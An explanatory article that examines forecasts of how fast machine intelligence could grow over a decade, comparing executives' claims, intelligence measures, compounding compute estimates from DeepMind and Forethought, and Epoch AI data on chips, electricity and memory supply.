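# How Much Will Machine Intelligence Grow in a Decade? The Claims, the Trends and the Record of AI Forecasting

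## What would it mean for the intelligence on Earth to grow?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work people otherwise do by thinking, such as translating a letter, writing a program or proving a theorem. The leading systems of 2026 are neural networks, programs that learn from huge numbers of examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. They run in data centres, which are buildings full of specialised chips. For about a decade, the chips, the spending on them and the efficiency of the programs have all grown quickly and fairly steadily. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), mostly at Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, calculate that ten more years of the same trends would multiply the computing power effectively available to AI by ten billion. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly the level of a person, and ASI for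 artificial superintelligence, far above it.) Company leaders go further and talk about growth in intelligence itself.

### The public claims

In February 2026 Sam Altman, who runs ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, told a summit in New Delhi that data centres could hold "more of the world's intellectual capacity" than everywhere else combined by the end of 2028 (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *India AI Impact Summit 2026*, 2026). He began the sentence with "If we are right", a condition that The Core (2026) kept and many retellings dropped. Altman also said that the projections could be wrong but insisted that they deserved serious thought, according to Outlook Business. By March the phrase had become "cognitive capacity", with the same date attached (Fortune, 2026).

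Elon Musk, who heads Tesla and the AI company xAI, spoke at Davos on 22 January 2026. According to the World Economic Forum transcript, he began one answer by saying "I don't know what's going to happen in 10 years". He then said he expected AI to be smarter than any single human by the end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest, and, "probably by 2030 or 2031", smarter than "all of humanity collectively".

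Masayoshi Son, founder of the Japanese investment group SoftBank, has predicted the largest multiple. In *Realizing Artificial Super Intelligence (ASI) for the Evolution of Humanity*, a message to shareholders dated 21 June 2024, Son (2024) predicted a superintelligence "ten thousand times more intelligent than humans" in about ten years, built from a network of AGI models that push each other forward. *Computers Will Be Smarter Than People In 30 Years, SoftBank CEO Says* (Pressman, 2017) reports that Son told a trade show in Barcelona in February 2017 that computers would overtake people within three decades. His later prediction was for a much greater intelligence, yet its date was about 2034 rather than about 2047.

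### Number, speed, quality and hardware

Altman, Musk and Son are not all talking about the same quantity. Altman's comparison only works between totals, with all the thinking that machines do on one side and all the thinking that people do on the other. The machine total rises whenever a company buys more chips and runs more copies of a system it already has, even if no system gets any cleverer. A person needs some twenty years of upbringing and schooling, while an operator can copy a trained AI, including everything it has in memory, like any other file.

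Total intelligence can also grow if systems become faster, even if their number stays the same. Genewein and colleagues point out that today's language models take in several books in seconds. Faster chips also shorten the time a system needs to work through a problem. But speed doesn't help with every problem. A clerk who works ten times faster can process ten times as many forms, but still can't solve a problem that is beyond every clerk.

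Son has mostly meant quality, the ability of the best single system. In Seoul in December 2025, he explained the figure of 10,000 by comparing the gap between AI and people to the gap between a human brain and a goldfish's, according to SpaceDaily's *Softbank's Son says super AI could make humans like fish* (2025). Goldfish could not do algebra even if there were more of them or they thought faster. If AI really stood to people as people stand to fish, the number of AI copies would not capture the difference in ability.

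In 2017, though, Son began his argument with hardware. Total Telecom (2017) reported his forecast that by 2018 one processor would have more transistors than a human brain has neurons, a number given as 30 billion. This compares only the number of parts, whereas a transistor is a switch and a neuron is a living cell with thousands of connections. Even a chip with enough transistors does nothing without software.

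Musk's phrase "all of humanity collectively" could refer to the total amount of intelligence or to its quality. He has also written on X that AI will probably exceed "the sum of all human intelligence" in four or five years. One user replied that all mammals together may well have more intelligence than all humans, which would be true but meaningless (*Elon Musk Predicts AI Will Eclipse Human Intelligence in 5 Years*, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East). The reply is partly right, because adding up minds tells us little when the extra minds cannot do the work in question. Mice, for example, cannot audit a company, however many there are. But AI systems already do a good deal of human work, and the total is what matters for work that can be split into many separate jobs.

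Genewein and colleagues define AGI and ASI without using such a sum. Their AGI is a system that performs at roughly the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. Their ASI must reliably beat groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and it must also finish sooner, say in a tenth of the time. They specify a date because better tools make people more capable, so a standard of "better than humans" keeps moving unless someone fixes which humans and which tools.

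### Why "10,000 times smarter" has no agreed meaning

A multiple needs a quantity that can be multiplied and something to compare it with, and Son has been inconsistent about both. The 2024 message compares superintelligence with "humans". *SoftBank's billionaire CEO says he was put on Earth* (Daniel, 2024) reported the comparison as one with the most intelligent person on the planet. *Softbank’s CEO says you’ll end up like a mindless goldfish* (Taylor, 2023) reported an October 2023 forecast that AI would be ten times as intelligent as all of humanity by 2030. A year later Junichi Miyakawa, who runs SoftBank's telecoms business, spoke of 10,000 times "the intelligence of humankind", according to the company's own account of the speech (SoftBank, 2024). If intelligence added up like weight, 10,000 times one person would be the combined intelligence of a small town, and 10,000 times humankind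 would be that of 80 trillion people.

It is harder to say what quantity would grow. In 2017 Son used IQ, the score people get on intelligence tests. Fortune (2017) reported his figure for computers as an IQ of 10,000, a hundred times the human average of 100, and The Japan Times (2017) reported the same figure for a single chip. Pressman, writing about the same speech in Fortune, instead reported an IQ a thousand times the average.

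Neither ratio means anything, because of how psychologists construct the score. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) describes how IQ began as a quotient, a child's mental age divided by the child's actual age and multiplied by 100. A ten-year-old who performed like a normal twelve-year-old scored 120, and a ten-year-old with an IQ of 10,000 would have to perform like a normal thousand-year-old. Psychologists now rank each person against a large group instead, and fit the ranks to a bell curve centered on 100 with, in the United States, a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 15. A score of 130 therefore means that someone did better than about 98% of people, not that they have 30% more of anything, just as a day at 20°C is not twice as hot as a day at 10°C. The top-ranked person among eight billion would score about 195, so ranking people cannot produce a score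 of 10,000, which is 660 standard deviations above the average.

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter wanted an absolute measure that would work for machines as well as people. They collected definitions from psychologists and AI researchers and boiled them down to one: intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent here is anything that acts and receives observations in return, and an environment is any world or game that hands out rewards for what the agent does. Their formula is

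$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here π is the agent, μ is one environment, and E is the set of environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward has a limit. V is the reward the agent can expect to collect in an environment. K is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. Simpler environments count for more, because each extra bit halves the weight. An environment that takes ten more bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much. The agent's universal intelligence, Υ, is the weighted sum of its expected rewards across all the environments in E.

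The definition has some advantages over a chess rating or an exam. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, scores very low because it is superb in one environment but useless in the rest. A trivial program that only remembers which action paid off after which observation scores higher. An agent's score also does not depend on who else took the test, as a ranking would.

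This measure still does not support the claim of a 10,000-fold increase. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes a version in which the rewards in any environment add up to at most one. The weights on the environments also add up to at most one, so no agent can score above one. If people score more than 0.0001, nothing can be 10,000 times as intelligent as a person in this sense. Nobody knows whether they do. Legg and Hutter wondered whether humans, whose brains are specialised for human senses, might score no better than some learning programs.

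No one can compute the score exactly, either. No procedure finds the shortest program for every environment, so K can only be approximated. The weights also depend on the programming language used to describe the environments, and no language is neutral. One built around lists, for example, gives list-like worlds shorter programs and therefore more weight. Legg and Veness tried a practical substitute. They generated random programs in a language of eight symbols, treated each program as a small world, ran simple learning agents in these worlds and averaged the rewards, on a scale where an agent acting at random would score zero. The result is a usable test for simple agents, but its worlds look nothing like a hospital or a law firm. Some critics reject the weighting on principle. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the link between intelligence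 and good decisions across many environments, but finds no good reason to give the simple ones more weight.

Legg and Hutter's measure, Υ, is also limited as a guide to the amount of intelligence on Earth because it measures only quality. They deliberately left out efficiency, so an agent that needs a whole data centre gets the same score as one that does equally well on a phone. Running a million separate copies of an agent also leaves the score of each unchanged. Genewein and colleagues, who include both Legg and Hutter, use Υ to think about what lies above human level and say explicitly that they do not mean it literally. Son has also loosened the definition of superintelligence. The Standard's *Talk of a bubble is blasphemy against AI says SoftBanks Son* still described it in June 2026 as "10,000 times smarter than a human", but in a shareholder message that month, *Leading ASI's Four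 Key Areas to Become the No. 1 Platform Provider*, Son (2026) argued that cognitive capability alone should not define it.

### What forecasters measure instead

Nobody can measure the total intelligence on Earth, so most long-range calculations start from something countable, compute, which is the computing power that people use to build or run AI. Its unit is the single arithmetic operation, or FLOP. Analysts often compare hardware to the H100, an Nvidia chip that performs about 10^15 (a million billion) operations per second. To add up a stock of different chips, they convert each type into "H100-equivalents".

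AI uses compute in two ways. Training builds a model by going through enormous amounts of data and adjusting the network's internal numbers until its answers improve. Inference runs the finished model to do work, such as answering a chatbot user's question. Very roughly, training compute affects how good the best system is, and inference compute affects how many copies can work at once and how fast. But inference compute can also improve the answers, because a model that spends more of it "thinking" before it answers often does better.

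Both chips and programs improve. Algorithmic efficiency rises when a program needs less compute to reach the same level of performance. In 2012 a network named AlexNet set a record at recognising objects in photographs. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed to train a model that matches it has since fallen about threefold a year. A laboratory with 1,000 chips that learns to get the same result with a third of the compute is in much the same position as one with 3,000 chips and the old methods. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some chosen date. The ten-billion-fold growth in the DeepMind calculation is growth in effective compute.

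### How yearly rates compound

Growth at a steady rate compounds, so a quantity that grows 1.5-fold each year is 2.25 times as large after two years and about 58 times as large after ten. The table applies the same calculation to the yearly rates that Genewein and colleagues give for the recent past.

| Growth per year | What has grown at about this rate | Factor after 5 years | Factor after 10 years |
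|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | Compute per dollar | 7.6 | 58 |
| 2.5× | Spending on AI hardware | 98 | 9,500 |
| 3× | Algorithmic efficiency | 243 | 59,000 |
| 4× | Compute in the largest training runs | 1,024 | 1 million |
| 10× | Effective compute | 100,000 | 10 billion |

Annual growth factors of 2.5 and 4 give similar results after one year, but after ten years the results differ by a factor of 110. The DeepMind figure of ten comes from a product of 11.25, which the researchers rounded down to be cautious. Without the rounding, the ten-year result would be 32 billion instead of 10 billion. They also cite a newer estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows sixfold a year instead of threefold, which would raise the ten-year result another thousandfold. Duration matters as much as rate. If tenfold growth stops after five years, the total is 100,000, which is a hundred-thousandth of the 10 billion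 reached after ten.

All of these figures are multiples of compute, and nobody knows how much ability a given increase in compute adds. Each tenfold increase may add one step of the same size, in which case ten billion times the effective compute would add ten steps. Or ability may rise in proportion to compute. Genewein and colleagues consider both possible, along with everything in between.

### Growth is not level

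A growth factor also omits the starting level. Altman and Musk predict that machines will have more intelligence than people by a certain date, which is a claim about level. The ten-billion-fold figure describes only growth, so it could be correct even if AI remained a minor part of the world's thinking, provided AI had started small enough.

Suppose, for illustration, that AI today does a millionth as much intellectual work as humankind, and that its work grows at one of the rates in the table. After ten years, AI would do about 0.006% as much as humans if its work grew 1.5-fold a year, and 1% as much at 2.5-fold. At fourfold it would match the human total, and at tenfold it would do 10,000 times as much. In the tenfold case, AI's work would have grown ten-billion-fold, but the intelligence on Earth, people included, would have grown only about 10,000-fold, because humans supplied nearly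 all of it at the start.

So testing Altman's date requires an estimate of the starting level, which means deciding how much hardware it takes to do one person's work. Such estimates are rough, and how much that matters again depends on the growth rate. If the starting level is wrong by a factor of a thousand, the crossing point moves by three years at tenfold annual growth and by seventeen years at 1.5-fold.

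## Where does the figure of a ten-billion-fold increase come from?

The ten-billion-fold figure comes from multiplying three yearly growth rates together and compounding the result over ten years. Genewein and colleagues took the rates from earlier studies and warn that all three are uncertain, so the total could be much larger or much smaller.

### Three growth rates multiplied

For about six decades, better manufacturing has raised the computing power that a dollar buys by about 1.5 times a year. Spending on AI hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year over the last decade. A company that spends 2.5 times as much on chips that are 1.5 times as good value gets 3.75 times the compute, which is close to the fourfold yearly growth of the largest training runs. With the threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, this makes

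$$1.5 \times 2.5 \times 3 = 11.25 \approx 10$$

and ten years of tenfold growth is 10^10, or ten billion. Genewein and colleagues also cite Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, for the tenfold rate.

The three growth rates contribute unequally to the total. The table shows how many factors of ten each one adds over the decade, and how much of the total would remain if that one source of growth stopped.

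| What grows | Growth per year | Factors of ten in ten years | Ten-year total without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute per dollar | 1.5× | 1.8 | 560 million |
| Spending on hardware | 2.5× | 4.0 | 3.4 million |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3× | 4.8 | 550,000 |

Better algorithms contribute the most to the increase and better chips the least, although the chip trend has run the longest and Genewein and colleagues think it may be the least uncertain. More than four fifths of the increase, counted in factors of ten, depends on two trends with only about a decade of data.

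Spending is the easiest of the three to check for plausibility. Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?* projects that, on current trends, a cluster of chips for training a leading model would cost over $100 billion by 2030. If the price then kept rising 2.5-fold a year, it would reach about $24 trillion in 2036, roughly a fifth of the world economy's current annual output. So it's hard to see spending growing this fast for the full ten years unless AI itself makes the economy much larger.

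Genewein and colleagues do not present the ten-year total as a forecast. They think the trends might continue without major obstacles until at least the end of this decade, which would mean growth of about 10,000-fold. They also write that the current way of building AI may equally well hit its limits by then.

### If spending stops growing

In a more cautious version of the calculation, investment stays level. Chips and algorithms together still improve 4.5-fold a year, which Genewein and colleagues round down to four. At that rate, a computing job that costs $1 billion today would cost $250 million after one year and just under $1,000 after ten. If algorithmic efficiency grows sixfold a year, as the newer estimate suggests, chips and algorithms together would improve ninefold a year, which is almost the full rate even with no growth in spending.

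Cheaper computing would matter even if the best AI systems stopped improving. Genewein and colleagues call this possibility "cognitive industrialization", in which today's AI abilities become cheap and available everywhere, and companies standardise automated intellectual work and build large-scale infrastructure for it.

Genewein and colleagues also apply the tenfold annual rate to a future human-level system, an AGI. Suppose it is so expensive at first that the world can run only 1,000 copies, and no better model follows. After one year there could be 10,000 copies, and after five years 100 million. The operators could instead run a million copies, each at a hundred times the original speed. The researchers ask whether this alone would amount to superintelligence, if not after five years then after ten or fifteen, and leave the question open.

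### The 25-fold estimate

Tenfold a year is at the lower end of published estimates. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse, of the research organisation Forethought, estimate that "AI research effort" is growing 25-fold a year. The term means the number of human researchers, working remotely, who would be needed to contribute as much to research as all running AI systems do. They reach their estimate in three steps.

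MacAskill and Moorhouse start with training. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, and algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year. Together, these increase effective training compute about 13.5-fold a year, which they call "over 10x". The growth rate of training compute is uncertain, and they note that its 90% confidence interval for 2022 to 2024 ran from 1.5-fold to 11.8-fold a year.

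They then convert better training into cheaper running, using the rule that doubling effective training compute roughly halves the cost of running a model of a given ability. Tenfold growth in training should therefore make running such a model about ten times cheaper. Prices seem to support this. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model released in late 2022, cost $20 per million tokens (fragments of words). By March 2025, a model that scored better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, cost about $0.04. That is a 500-fold fall in about two and a quarter years, or about fifteenfold a year. If the fall had taken three years, the rate would be about eightfold a year.

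The last step is to multiply the tenfold gain by the growth in compute available for inference, which is about 2.5-fold a year. If companies used all of the gains to run more copies of equally able systems, the "AI population" would grow 25-fold a year.

This calculation and the DeepMind one use the figure 2.5 for different quantities. MacAskill and Moorhouse mean yearly growth in computing power itself, and base it partly on the total computing power of installed Nvidia chips, which grew about 2.3-fold a year from 2019. Genewein and colleagues mean yearly growth in spending, and account separately for improvements in the chips' value for money. Over ten years, physical compute would grow about 9,500-fold in MacAskill and Moorhouse's calculation and 550,000-fold in the DeepMind one. MacAskill and Moorhouse's 25-fold estimate is higher only because of its second step, the tenfold yearly fall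 in running costs.

Developers also improve models after the main training, for example by teaching them to use tools or to choose among several draft answers. Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude, informally estimated this gain at threefold a year, which would raise the yearly growth factor from 25 to 75. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention the higher figure but leave it out of their baseline.

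They also write that AI research effort is growing 600 times faster than human research effort, which increases by about 4% a year. The 600 is a ratio of yearly percentage increases, because 25-fold growth is an increase of 2,400%, and 2,400 divided by 4 is 600. But this ratio depends on the period chosen, and monthly growth rates for the same two trends give a ratio of 94. Doubling times are a fairer comparison. At these rates, AI research effort doubles about every two and a half months and human effort about every eighteen years, a difference of about 80-fold.

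### Four totals for two decades

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate each factor separately, once for the decade from 2025 and once for the decade after AI research effort matches that of human researchers, a point they call parity. They do not simply extend 25-fold annual growth over ten years, which would give about 10^14.

| Scenario | Training compute | Algorithmic efficiency | Inference compute | AI research effort | Average per year |
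|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coming decade, moderate | 10^4 | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^11 | 12× |
| Coming decade, rapid | 10^4 | 10^9 | 10^4 | 10^17 | 50× |
| After parity, conservative | no growth | 10^4 | 10^3 | 10^7 | 5× |
| After parity, aggressive | 10^3 | 10^7 | 10^4 | 10^14 | 25× |

In the moderate scenario, the compute used in training runs grows another 10,000-fold before electrical power runs short, and algorithms improve in step with it. At the recent ratio, each tenfold increase in training compute comes with a 5.4-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency, so a 10,000-fold increase comes with an 835-fold gain, which MacAskill and Moorhouse round up to 1,000. Genewein and colleagues instead assume that algorithms improve threefold a year regardless of compute, which gives a 59,000-fold gain over the same ten years. Neither paper has evidence about how fast algorithms improve when compute stops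 growing quickly, because that has not happened in the period they draw on.

The rapid scenario differs from the moderate one only in the algorithms, where it adds a software feedback loop: AI improves AI software, and the improved software does the next round of research. MacAskill and Moorhouse give this loop about an even chance, and it accounts for the whole millionfold difference between the two totals. To show that there is room for such a gain, they cite a 2021 estimate by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that a person's lifetime learning takes the equivalent of about 10^24 operations. If a future model needed 10^29 operations to become as capable as a person, it would be learning 100,000 times less efficiently. Matching the brain's efficiency would therefore fall short of a millionfold gain, so they also have to argue that software can become far more efficient than the brain.

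Their text contradicts their tables in two places. For the rapid decade, the text gives a total of 10^16, but the table gives 10^17. In the text, they start from the moderate scenario's ten-million-fold growth in effective training compute, apply "another factor of one million-fold" and arrive at a trillion. Ten million times a million is ten trillion, and with that correction the text agrees with the table.

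The other discrepancy is larger. The table gives a total of 10^7, or ten million, for the conservative decade after parity. A few pages later, MacAskill and Moorhouse describe the low end of the same range as "a ten billion-fold increase", a thousand times more. They must have meant the figure in the table, since its factors multiply to 10^7 and they use 10^7 to work out how much technological progress would follow. So "ten billion-fold" is a mistake, and its agreement with the DeepMind figure is a coincidence.

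### Does the product count one gain twice?

These totals include hardware growth twice, as training compute and as inference compute. In the moderate scenario, the two account for eight of the eleven factors of ten, although both come from the same build-out of data centres.

Counting an increase in chips twice can be legitimate, because the same chips can train a model and then run it. Suppose a company doubles its stock of chips and puts twice as much compute into training its next model. If the new model is no more capable than the last but needs half as much compute to run, the company can run four times as many copies as before, because it also has twice as many chips to run them on. This result depends completely on the rule that doubling effective training compute halves the compute needed to run a model of the same capability.

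MacAskill and Moorhouse assume in their main text that halving the compute needed to run a model takes a twofold increase in effective training compute, but they conclude in a footnote that it takes a fourfold increase. Training compute depends on the size of a model multiplied by the amount of data it is trained on. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that, to get the most from a given amount of training compute, developers should increase size and data about equally. A model half as large then needs half the data, and so a quarter of the training compute, but it still uses half as much compute to produce each token. Results from a simple board game support something close to the main text's rule, since ten times more compute in training could replace about fifteen times more compute during play.

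If the footnote is right, running costs fall only with the square root of effective training compute. If that compute grows tenfold a year, running costs would then fall by a factor of 3.2 a year, and the AI population would grow about eightfold a year instead of 25-fold. Over ten years, it would grow by a factor of about one billion instead of 95 trillion.

More recent evidence is closer to the footnote. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses an estimate that the inference compute needed for a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, has fallen about 3.2-fold a year, after removing the effect of better hardware. This estimate rests on a small number of models over a short period, so the paper combines it with three estimates based on training, which lowers the figure to about 2.5-fold a year.

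Prices fell so much faster partly because the newer model in the comparison is smaller. GPT-3.5 had 175 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and the cheap model of 2025 had 8 billion. The arithmetic per token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so the newer model needs about 22 times less. The remaining factor of about 23 in the 500-fold fall must have come from elsewhere, such as cheaper chips, fuller use of each chip or thinner profit margins.

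Cheaper chips really are counted twice if we take the tenfold annual fall in token prices as a measure of efficiency and multiply it by the 2.5-fold annual growth in the stock of computing power. They lower the price per token, and they also help to explain why the stock grows so fast. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the improvement in computing power per dollar at about 1.35-fold a year. Dividing by that once reduces the combined growth from 25-fold a year to between 18- and 19-fold, which makes a twentyfold difference over a decade.

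The square-root rule reduces the four totals much more. The total for the moderate decade falls from 100 billion to about 30 million, and the total for the rapid one from 10^17 to about 30 billion. For the decade after parity, the range becomes 100,000 to one billion. These totals may be somewhat too low, because engineers can also make a model cheaper to run without training a smaller one, for example by storing its parameters less precisely. The totals are still enormous, and MacAskill and Moorhouse's main argument, that AI could bring a century of technological progress in a decade, requires at most a 10,000-fold increase in research effort.

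The same problem affects the DeepMind example of the 1,000 AGIs. Its threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency comes from measurements of training, such as the compute needed to match AlexNet, but the number of copies depends on the compute needed to run them. Under the square-root rule, running efficiency would improve only 1.7-fold a year, and the 1,000 copies would become about 12 million after five years instead of 100 million. In the cautious version, if the $1 billion job consists of running models rather than training them, it would cost about $70,000 after ten years instead of just under $1,000.

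### More capacity or more ability

Even with every step corrected, the products measure how much AI work the available hardware could run. To convert this capacity into research effort, MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that twice as many equally able AI researchers contribute twice as much, an assumption they call reasonable but open to disagreement. They also assume that the share of inference compute devoted to research stays about constant.

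They think this baseline is probably too low, because developers can use better training to build smarter models instead of cheaper ones. Exceptional people can achieve things that no number of ordinary people can. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the strongest chess player alive, won a single game against "the world", a team of tens of thousands of people who voted on each move after four world-class players had made suggestions. If new AI systems surpass earlier ones in the way Kasparov surpassed good players, counting copies will understate the growth.

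But the example also shows the weakness of a figure that counts copies. If the models do not become much smarter, the extra copies may help as little as the extra voters did. A company also cannot use the same training gain to make a model both smarter and cheaper to run. If it makes its next model smarter instead of cheaper, the gain in running cost drops out of the calculation, and the gain in ability that replaces it has no agreed unit. The figure of 10^11 is an estimate of copies only if all the extra training goes into making models cheaper, and MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves observe that people mostly use models close to the best available.

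Genewein and colleagues are more cautious about what the extra capacity could do. Giving today's models more time per question improves their answers at first, but performance then levels off. Large groups of AI systems might achieve much more than their members could alone, as companies and research institutes do, but larger groups also need more coordination. Genewein and colleagues list several open research questions, including which tasks such groups could do better and by how much.

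## How fast is AI hardware growing, and how long can that last?

Two of the three growth rates behind the ten-billion-fold figure concern hardware. One is the growth in computing power per dollar, and the other is the growth in companies' spending. Nobody keeps a register of the world's AI chips, but most of the companies that sell them publish quarterly accounts, which Epoch AI uses to estimate how many chips exist and how fast the number is rising.

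### Counting the world's AI chips

Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, reports its revenue from data-centre products but seldom the number of chips it sells. Epoch AI splits the revenue among chip models, mostly by following Nvidia's commentary on its results, and then divides each model's share by an estimated price. For the first quarter of 2025, for example, it estimates B200 sales of about $19 billion at $37,000 a chip, or about 520,000 chips. A B200 can perform about 2.5 times as many operations per second as an H100, so Epoch AI counts those chips as 1.3 million H100-equivalents.

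The estimates for Google's own chips, called TPUs, rely on the accounts of their supplier, Broadcom. The estimates for Amazon's chips are the least certain. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* puts the usual margin of error at a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, or roughly five months of growth at the current pace. The Nvidia estimates can be checked against a figure from the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who disclosed that it had sold 4 million chips of the H100's generation by October 2025. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates for the H100 and the closely related H200 add up to 4.3 million.

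In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, using accounts that ended in late October 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) later estimated that companies had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025. Data centres need time to install chips, so about 16 million of these were running if the delay was one quarter, or about 12 million if it was two.

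The total has risen a great deal since then. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, compute capacity grew 2.6-fold over the latest year, and Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents for Google alone in the third quarter of 2026. If the total grows 2.6-fold during 2026, it will end the year at about 50 million.

### Why the published growth rates differ

Epoch AI has published several growth rates for AI hardware that look inconsistent at first. The best known is 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90% confidence interval from 2.7 to 4.1. Epoch AI fitted this trend to the amount sold each quarter, although its chart presents it as growth in total capacity.

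Growth slowed during the period that average covers. Quarterly sales grew about sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. One year of sixfold growth followed by two years of 2.5-fold growth averages 3.3-fold a year, so the old and new figures are consistent. The 2.3-fold yearly growth of Nvidia's chips since 2019 also suggests that 2023 was exceptional and that 2.5-fold growth is closer to normal.

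Growth in the stock of chips lags growth in sales. The stock tripled in 2025, while sales grew 2.7-fold. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock will grow about 2.7-fold in 2026, 2.6-fold in 2027 and then close to 2.5-fold a year. The measured 2.6-fold growth for the latest year is about what one would expect.

Epoch AI finds some evidence that growth is slowing further, but it is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between two generations of chips. Nvidia had not yet booked any sales of its new Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July 2026.

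H100-equivalents also leave out part of the improvement, because they compare only peak arithmetic speed. When a model works through a long task, a chip spends much of its time fetching data from memory. Epoch AI estimates that the memory bandwidth of the chips shipped (the amount of data they can fetch per second) has grown 4 to 4.5-fold a year. Capacity for these long tasks grew 4.6-fold in the same year that arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. Some of that gain comes from memory catching up with arithmetic, and once memory is no longer the bottleneck, growth will again be limited by arithmetic capacity.

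### Spending, data centres and training runs

Different parts of the build-out grow at very different rates. The table lists Epoch AI's estimates, with doubling times converted into yearly factors.

| What grows | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.5× | since 2023 |
| Capital spending of the largest cloud companies | 1.7× | recent years |
| Electrical power of the largest data centre | 2.3× | since mid-2024 |
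| Compute sold per quarter | 2.5× | since 2024 |
| Compute of the largest data centre | 3.3× | since August 2024 |
| Compute available to OpenAI | 4× | end of 2023 to end of 2025 |
| Compute used in the largest training runs | 5× | since 2020 |

Spending growth of 1.7-fold a year and chip improvement of 1.5-fold multiply to about 2.5-fold, which matches the growth in compute sold. Genewein and colleagues' DeepMind calculation uses 2.5 for spending alone and then adds chip improvement on top. At the rate the recent global figures support, physical compute would grow about 9,500-fold over ten years, not the 550,000-fold their calculation gives. Their higher rate fits the largest training runs better, since the cost of those runs has risen 3.5-fold a year according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*.

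Even the 1.5 for chips could prove too high. Performance per dollar barely changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, such as the B200. Since the early 2010s, it has doubled about every two and a half years, or grown about 1.3-fold a year. Part of this gain came from storing numbers less precisely, since halving the bits per number roughly doubles a chip's speed. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* points out that common formats have already shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, which leaves little or no room for further cuts.

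The largest data centres have grown faster than the world total. In September 2024 the largest was Colossus 1, built by Musk's xAI, with 100,000 H100-equivalents. By November 2026 its successor in Memphis, Colossus 2, had 1.5 million. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to have 3.7 million by January 2028. If no other site is larger by then, the size of the largest data centre will have doubled about every eleven months after November 2026, compared with every seven months between September 2024 and November 2026.

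A single company's compute can grow faster than the world's for a while if the company takes a larger share of the total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) shows that OpenAI's compute rose about 17-fold in two years, from roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents to 1.7 million. But OpenAI and Anthropic together already used 15 to 20% of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute keeps growing fourfold a year while the world's grows 2.5-fold, a 20% share would reach 100% in about three and a half years, around the middle of 2029, and their compute could then grow no faster than the world's.

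Developers could keep enlarging their biggest training runs for several years after growth in the world's stock of AI chips slows, by giving those runs a larger share of the chips. The largest run Epoch AI lists trained xAI's Grok 4 and took about 5 × 10^26 operations. The 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025 could have done that work in about a day, even at a third of their peak speed. No run will get anything like the whole stock, because laboratories also need chips for experiments and for serving customers.

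### Electricity

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (April 2025) reported that the performance of the leading systems had doubled every nine months. If that trend continued, the leading system of 2030 would have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts (GW) of power, the output of about nine large nuclear reactors. Growth has been faster since then. The largest sites now draw about 1 GW, and if power keeps doubling every ten months, as it has recently, the largest site would draw about 20 GW by the middle of 2030.

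The chips Epoch AI had counted worldwide by January 2026 would draw over 10 GW. Servers, cooling and other equipment would bring the total to roughly 20 GW. Leading chips become about 40% more energy-efficient each year, so if compute grows 2.5-fold a year, electricity use grows about 1.8-fold. It would rise from 20 GW at the end of 2025 to about 370 GW five years later, three quarters of what the United States uses on average today. After ten years it would be almost twice what the world now generates.

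Energy efficiency and performance per dollar have improved at about the same rate, so each dollar spent on chips adds about as much electricity demand as it did before. If spending on chips levels off, growth in electricity demand will slow too. Construction time is a separate constraint. Companies can build a gigawatt-scale data centre in about two years, so most of the very large sites that will run in 2028 are already under construction or in planning.

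### Packaging, memory and chip factories

Advanced AI chips require three scarce inputs: processors etched onto silicon wafers, stacks of very fast memory, and advanced packaging, the process that joins the two. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest American designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's supply of this memory and of the main packaging process, but only about 12% of the most advanced processor wafers.

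Packaging and memory were therefore the tighter limits, because AI companies could not get more by outbidding makers of phones and laptops and had to wait for new capacity. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all leading AI chips, could package about 14,500 wafers a month at the end of 2023. Its capacity grew 2.6-fold in 2024, to 37,500, and 1.9-fold in 2025, to 70,000. The fast-memory market grew from $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025, and by the end of 2025 memory may have been the tightest limit.

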